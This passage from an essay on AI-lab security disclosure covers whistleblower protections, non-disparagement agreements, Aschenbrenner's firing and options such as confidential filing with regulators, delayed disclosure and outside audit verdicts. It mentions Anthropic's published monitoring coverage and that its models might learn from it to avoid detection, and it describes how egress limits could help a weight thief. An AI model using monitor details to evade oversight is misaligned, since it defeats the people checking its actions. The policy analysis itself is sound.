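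In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would fit the case much better. It would protect employees who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, whether or not the lapse broke a law. Congress does not seem to have passed it as of early December 2026.

Private agreements can discourage people from speaking out even when the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice, and two months after the report Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. Anthropic now promises that such terms will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the terms exist.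 The promise does not cover trade secrets, so a former engineer could say that Anthropic's security worried them but might still get into trouble for telling a journalist which control was off and where.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company punished an employee for raising security concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets or model weights, and later shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI says he had leaked information and that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, his may have made other employees more reluctant to write to the board.

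### How much would disclosure help a thief?

Disclosing some details of a company's security would help an attacker. A thief could use a list of clusters with no limit on outgoing data to choose a target, and the exact limit on other clusters to work out how slowly to copy the weights. But knowing that a rule was off on one cluster in June and has been on ever since is of little use to anyone planning a theft in December.

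Anthropic has published details that a cautious security team might have withheld. In October 2024 it described 17 kinds of security measure it planned or already had, including fake model weights meant to expose intruders. In August 2026 it published how much of its internal AI use its monitors examine. For example, they examine a quarter of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools. Its own models might learn from this how to avoid detection, so the company evidently thinks openness is sometimes worth the risk. This weakens any general argument for secrecy about weight security, but it doesn't show that every detail is safe to publish.

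A company could give the details to a regulator in confidence. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to give the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks, and SB 53 requires companies that redact their published documents to keep the redacted information for five years. A regulator could compare the company's public claims with its records. The public would have to trust the regulator to understand the material and to protect it, since a collection of every company's weaknesses would be a target for theft.

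Delaying disclosure works well for problems a company can fix quickly. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. On the same schedule, the company could disclose the lapse on its cluster in September, long after restoring the rule. Delay helps less with a weakness that takes years to repair, such as dependence on a cloud provider whose staff can reach the machines.

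In those cases, an outside reviewer could publish a verdict without the details. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps its security inspection reports on power plants confidential but publishes cover letters that indicate whether inspectors found problems. For an AI company, the reviewer could say which tier it tested, whether the company met it, and whether any required control had been off during the year. Customers and legislators would learn more from this than from a redacted appendix, and a thief would learn very little.

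The law may discourage the candour that all these methods depend on. If a company's SB 53 framework includes the two-person rule, announcing that the rule was off could provide the main evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million. California could lessen this conflict by reducing penalties for lapses that a company reports promptly and fixes, but not for false statements or lapses that managers deliberately left in place.
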